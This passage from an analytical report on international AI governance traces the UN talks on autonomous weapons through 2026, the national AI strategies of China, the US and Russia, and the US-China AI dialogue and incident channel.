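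Opponents replied that the law already covers every weapon, whatever its technology, and that states only need to apply it better. They also expected autonomy to bring benefits. The United States submitted a paper on how autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Delegations also heard about an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare sonar signals with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian vessel. Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel at the US Military Academy, told the group that if autonomy improved compliance with the law, using it would be more ethical than not using it.

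The argument from precision depended on technology that did not yet work reliably. Mary Cummings, an engineer at Duke University, thought autonomous weapons would distinguish between targets far better than people do if developers first solved the problems with computer perception. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, warned that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with high confidence.

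All four weapons that delegations presented as examples also targeted objects (incoming shells, ships, tanks and mines), so they are poor evidence about a weapon that picks out individual people. One suggestion in the debate was to distinguish anti-personnel from anti-materiel systems, which would let states restrict the first kind without giving up defences against mortar fire.

The supporters' case also had a weakness, because without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons it was difficult to explain what a treaty would forbid that existing law allowed. Some delegations thought that autonomous weapons already existed, while others said existing weapons were not the subject of the talks. Negotiators could have started without a definition and written one themselves, but the lack of one gave governments that wanted to wait a respectable reason to do so.

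Verification was even harder, because inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack may depend on its software. Some delegations objected that even checking other countries' legal reviews of weapons could interfere in those countries' affairs. Without a way to detect cheating, a treaty would do little to reassure rivals who feared falling behind, the problem Dafoe raised about AI agreements in general.

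### Measuring progress

Talks that have not produced a treaty may still have made progress. The best evidence is a new mandate, because it changes what negotiators are allowed to do. Newly agreed text shows that even the reluctant states have accepted something. New statements by individual governments are easier to find, but under a consensus rule they change the outcome only if they come from a government that was blocking agreement.

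By these measures, 2018 brought no real change in the mandate, modest progress in the text, and several new supporters of a ban. The best-known record of supporters came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 that wants to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It tracked positions using governments' statements at the meetings, its members' notes from the room, and direct questions to delegations. This filled a gap in the official report. The campaign also recorded when each country first called for a ban, so that others could check the statement.

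The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017), published that May, listed 19 countries. The list grew to 22 in November 2017 and to 26 in April 2018, when Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018), dated 22 November, listed 28, and *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) listed 30.

China's name has an asterisk on the list because, when the campaign asked for details, the Chinese delegation replied that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. A country could accept such a ban and still build a stockpile. The Washington Times (2018) missed this distinction in August 2018, when it described the list as countries that had endorsed "a full ban" and said that it included China.

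The list of 28 countries also left out the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all of which were developing the technology. A ban that only the 28 joined would probably have stopped few weapons programmes.

At least three of the 28 states could not have helped form a consensus, because they were not parties to the convention. Egypt had signed but not ratified it, while Ghana and Zimbabwe attended only as observers. The official report does not list Bolivia, another of the 28, as a participant in either 2018 session.

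Group statements can inflate support further. In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* announced that most states wanted a binding instrument, a claim based largely on the Non-Aligned Movement's expressed hope for one. Six months later, the campaign's own list had only 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law. A government can go along with its bloc's statement and do nothing to promote it, so a careful tracker records bloc statements separately from the positions states take themselves.

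According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*, at least 49 countries raised autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2018, up from 34 in 2017 and 16 in 2013. This count measures attention rather than support, because a government can raise the subject to argue against a treaty. In a poll the campaign commissioned in December 2018, 59 per cent of Russians and 52 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. With samples of 500 to 1,000 people per country, the margin of error is at least three percentage points, so the American result does not establish a majority.

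A later report from Human Rights Watch described how 97 countries had responded to the issue. These descriptions take longer to read than a total, but they can explain a position like China's. The report is not an independent check on the campaign's list, because the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, came from Human Rights Watch.

The count is still useful, because supporters could give up on consensus and negotiate a treaty among themselves, and the number of willing governments would then matter a great deal. The landmine treaty of 1997 came about this way, without the United States, Russia or China.

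### The talks up to November 2026

The mandate did change, but slowly. The table combines Digital Watch's history and the 2018 report with later mandates from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Decision | Task | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| **2013** | "Discuss" questions about the technology | None intended |
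| **August 2018, recommendation for 2019** | Meet and adopt a report | None specified |
| **2023** | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | Left open |
| **November 2026** | "Elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | Left open |

The expert group completed the 2023 task in early September 2026. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This was progress, because in 2018 the group had not agreed on any definition.

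The final characterization left some old disputes unresolved. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final version says only that they operate together. A distant sensor that sometimes supplies data to a weapon might therefore count as part of it. The reference to loss of life also favours those who wanted to limit the talks to lethal weapons. In 2018 several delegations had objected that this limit would leave out injuries and damage to civilian property.

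The parties met for a review conference in Geneva that November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened in closed sessions. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

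The parties will not decide whether the result should be binding until the drafting is finished. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, much as both had in 2018. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. So three of the four governments that Amnesty International identified as resisting a treaty in November 2018 were still resisting one eight years later.

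The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the glass was half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is stronger than any before it, because the group now has to produce an instrument instead of a list of possible elements. But decisions still require consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block the text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary.

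Support had meanwhile grown well beyond the 28 countries of 2018, though the later totals measure different kinds of support. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states during the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST makes a weaker claim about the same 98, describing them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research counted just over 70 states that accepted the expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations.

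Votes in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, show even more states in support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of the Assembly's committees, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution does not bind the states that voted for it, and the following month the campaign counted 98 states as open to a binding instrument.

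Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch had urged in January 2019. That would remove the veto, and a treaty might still put some pressure on countries that refused to sign. But the United States and Russia could stay out and keep developing the weapons, and each could cite the other's absence as a reason.

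## Checking what the United States, China and Russia agreed

Lists of AI initiatives usually record how many governments joined each one, but not whether the countries most capable in AI joined the same one. A text signed by 25 governments can look stronger than one signed by two, even if those two countries have most of the leading AI laboratories.

How much a country's absence from an agreement matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Two countries can share the cost of a research centre even if no others join, but an agreement to slow a race needs every serious competitor. In the earlier example of countries A and B, a country that was careful while the other went fast did worse than if it had gone fast too. A pledge of caution that leaves out the fastest developer could therefore harm the countries that keep it.

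### Who belonged to what

Choosing the countries before looking at any list of signatories helps avoid favoring those that signed. The table covers the United States and China, which led in AI; Russia, which was well behind them in research but is a major military power; and five other countries with strong research or large markets. "Yes" means that on 31 December 2018 the government had accepted the text or belonged to the body responsible for it.

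| Initiative | US | China | Russia | EU | Japan | UK | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European declaration** | No | No | No | Member states | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Nordic-Baltic declaration** | No | No | No | Some member states | No | No | No | No |
| **Charlevoix vision** | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Canada–France panel** | No | No | No | France only | No | No | No | Yes |
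| **OECD work on AI principles** | Yes | No | No | Takes part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Council of Europe charter on AI in courts** | No | No | Yes | Member states | No | Yes | No | No |
| **G20 digital ministers' text** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Guiding principles on autonomous weapons** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China appear together in only two of the eight rows, and Russia and India appear in both. The four countries committed to little in either text. The G20 ministers encouraged countries to help people and businesses benefit from new technology, and states could later abandon the weapons principles.

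The number of entries a country has is a poor measure of its involvement. Russia has three and China two, but Russia's extra entry is a charter on AI in courts, which has little to do with competition between great powers. Russia is included because it was a member of the Council of Europe until 2022. The table omits SC 42, the standards committee, because the American and Chinese delegates who worked together there represented standards bodies.

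A "No" can also have several causes. China and India had no opportunity to sign the Charlevoix vision because it was a text for G7 members. The United States was an obvious candidate for the Canada–France panel, whose founders were still recruiting. A compiler should record separately whether a country declined, was still deciding or had no opportunity to join, because only a refusal is evidence of disagreement.

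### China's plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, dated the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan 8 July 2017 but published it on 20 July, so trackers give both dates. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the plan's three goals. China's AI was to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030.

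In the plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the government also promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI, study shared problems such as safety supervision, and deepen cooperation on international rules. It was more ambitious about technical standards, and encouraged Chinese companies to help draft international ones or lead the work.

China's promise on global governance had no deadline, forum or proposed rule, so China could keep it by sending a delegation to Geneva, which it did. The technological goals had dates, but people could easily disagree about what counts as "world-leading".

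DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists four principles behind the plan: leading in breakthrough technologies, concentrating resources on major projects, letting the market drive commercial use, and promoting open-source sharing. Open-source sharing could also benefit foreign researchers, since anyone can usually download the software, but this would be harmony in Keohane's sense rather than coordination.

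The plan is also weak evidence of what the Chinese state had done by 2018. In February 2018, seven months after the plan, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) described the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion". It also pointed out that China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. China's position in AI at the time probably owed more to those companies than to the plan.

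Eight years later, China returned to global governance in more detail with a plan released at a conference in Shanghai. The plan, reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". China had clearly kept its 2017 aim, but one government's plan doesn't show that any other government agreed with it.

### The United States without a strategy

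The US government had no overall AI strategy in 2018, but in 2016 the Obama White House had held a series of workshops on AI, starting in Seattle, and published a 58-page report. According to GeekWire, the report called for better information sharing, more training and targeted support for research.

More than 100 researchers, officials and executives attended a summit on AI that the Trump administration held on 10 May 2018. *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* (O'Brien, 2018) reported that day that President Trump had said little, if anything, about AI. The White House kept the media out of the summit, so outsiders depend largely on the official account, *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2018).

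As the title suggests, the summit was about the American economy, and other countries' policies were at most a secondary subject. The technology executives wanted the government to invest in AI and adopt policies that would strengthen the economy without displacing jobs. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told them some job losses were inevitable but that "we can't sit idle".

American officials did negotiate on AI elsewhere. The White House listed "leading international AI negotiations" among its AI policy achievements. Its science office led the US delegations to the G7's technology meetings in 2017 and 2018, and in March 2018 it negotiated a ministers' statement that linked AI to economic growth and public trust. "Leading" is the administration's own description, and Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018. But the White House account does show that a government can help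 write international texts, in this case with allies, before it has a strategy at home.

The United States still had no national AI strategy at the end of 2018. The *November 2018 Update* (2018) from the NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior federal officials, reported that the committee was still working to update the 2016 national AI research plan. That plan covered only research, so even the new version would not have been a national strategy.

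Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, through the defence act for the 2019 financial year, which Trump signed in August 2018. The commission's tasks included studying how the United States could keep its technological advantage, but also considering trends in international cooperation and the risks of military AI, including how a conflict might escalate. The commission had produced nothing by the end of 2018, so at that date the act is evidence only of Congress's concerns.

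The commission's final report, in 2021, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

### Putin's remark

Russia's best-known statement on AI before 2019 came from a televised lesson that President Vladimir Putin held in the Yaroslavl region on 1 September 2017, the start of the Russian school year. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records that organisers expected more than a million children to watch. AI was one of many technologies in the programme, which included videos on nuclear icebreakers, a heavy space rocket and telemedicine.

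Putin told the pupils that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Articles about an AI race often quoted this sentence. Fortune (2017) noted that some outlets had reported it as a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, which was not what Putin had said. He had also said it would be strongly undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its knowledge with other countries.

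Putin's remark was not entirely peaceful in context. The Associated Press (2017) reported that he also predicted wars between drones, in which the side that lost its drones would have to surrender. His promise to share was easy to make because it depended on Russia taking the lead, and he did not say what Russia would share or with whom.

A speech to schoolchildren is poor evidence of policy. Russia had AI programmes in 2018 but did not adopt a national strategy until October 2019. Its opposition in Geneva to negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons is better evidence of how much coordination it would accept.

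### Whether there was a race

Rhetoric was a bad guide to policy in all three countries. Russia's president made the most famous remark about leadership in AI, but his government had no overall plan. The American president had hardly mentioned AI, although American companies were among the leaders in it. China had a detailed plan, but its officials were only beginning to carry it out.

Competition becomes the kind of race that Dafoe described if governments want to be ahead of others, respond to what rivals do, and give up some safety to move faster. The evidence from 2018 is strong for the first condition. China set its goals in relation to the rest of the world, and keeping American leadership in AI was an official aim of the White House summit.

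Some evidence suggests that governments were responding to one another. China justified its plan partly by pointing out that other major countries were treating AI as a national priority. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on possible new export controls for emerging technologies, including AI. Export controls are a better sign of rivalry than research grants, because a government that restricts exports gives up sales to slow someone else down. But the department was still consulting and had not yet decided which products to restrict.

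The evidence that governments were already giving up safety is much weaker. The closest case is the American effort to remove regulatory barriers to AI. But companies usually want fewer rules whether or not they have Chinese competitors, so this policy would have been plausible without a race. It seems that rivalry was shaping policy by the end of 2018, above all in China, but that a race at the expense of safety was still mostly a fear about the future.

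American policy later became more openly competitive. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department acted on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping to discuss cooperation on AI and other matters.

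### Contacts before 2019

Both the United States and China accepted the two multilateral texts in the table. The best available evidence on bilateral arrangements is a later history by Fudan University in Shanghai, which traces the two governments' official dialogue on AI to the San Francisco summit of November 2023. If that is right, they had no such dialogue in 2018, though a history of talks between leaders might leave out a minor arrangement between two ministries.

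There is less evidence on the United States and Russia. Both accepted the weapons principles and the G20 text, but neither was a bilateral understanding.

The United States had already made agreements on computer security with both Russia and China. In 2013 it agreed with Russia to set up a hotline for serious cyber incidents. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. AI systems can be used in a cyberattack, but neither agreement set rules for AI, so they are precedents rather than AI agreements.

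Experts can also meet when governments don't, in what diplomats call track-two dialogue. The participants, typically academics and former officials, can discuss awkward subjects without committing anyone. A Chinese–American series on AI and security began in 2019, too late to count towards what had been achieved by 2018. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a round held in Dubai in November 2025. The more than 30 participants included Colin Kahl, a former US deputy secretary of defence according to the centre.

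The Dubai participants discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and worked through particular scenarios. They also tried to understand what each side meant by "loss of control". Such work may help later negotiators avoid misunderstanding each other. To show that it had helped, a researcher would need to find the experts' terms or proposals in an official text.

### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

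American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was clearer than most of the joint texts of 2018 because it concerned one decision and ruled out handing it to a machine.

The statement changed little for the United States, whose official policy already required human control in 2022. It was more significant for China, which had not made this commitment jointly with Washington before. The two governments provided no way to check compliance, which would have been very hard because outsiders cannot inspect the software in another country's nuclear command system. Although Russia was not part of it, the statement came close to what the American commission had recommended three years earlier.

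The talks then stopped. The aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described a two-year halt in direct contact on AI safety, which seemed likely to end with Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks. Trade negotiators took charge of the subject, and Fudan University expected them to focus on practical questions such as export controls.

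In May the US and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. On 24 September Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a first session had taken place during recent trade talks in the United States. Two days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to "establish" a dialogue, with the next round in November. The word "next" suggests that the session during the trade talks was the first round, so all three reports concern the same dialogue and belong in one entry.

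The September announcement followed Xi's state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Late that night the White House published a fact sheet on the dialogue and on a new channel for reporting AI incidents. Anyone who tracks agreements using the first reports from a summit should therefore check again a few days later.

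The check should also cover the U.S. and Chinese governments' own accounts. The table compares what each published or said about the September and November 2026 meetings. The September texts are as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
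| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel for incidents** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Human control, November meeting** | Leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control; military decisions not mentioned |

The difference in names is trivial, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The two accounts of September otherwise agree closely, which is good evidence that both governments accepted the same thing.

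But the agreement was modest. The dialogue is for exchanging views, which is not yet coordination. The channel could lead to more, because a government that used it would have to tell a rival about a failure it might prefer to hide. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

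ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. For AI incidents involving weapons, this could matter as much as the new channel.

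Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out American expectations in a speech in November. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes plans for the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to tell each other about serious incidents. Neither country committed to slowing development. The talks might reduce the damage that fast AI programmes do, but they do not change each country's reward for getting ahead.

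Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which would be a notable step beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. However, he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" military actions or operations. The narrower version would allow an army to let a machine choose individual targets in a battle that a person had ordered.

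The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. It presents this as Xi's own statement and doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. China may well have agreed to something, but an outsider can't tell what without a joint text.

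The leaders also disagreed about rules for AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In Geneva the same month, the United States similarly preferred voluntary norms on autonomous weapons.

The agreements on a dialogue and an incident channel were between the United States and China. Russia took no part in them, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported that Putin was expected to join the other two presidents for talks in China. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese account mentions that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
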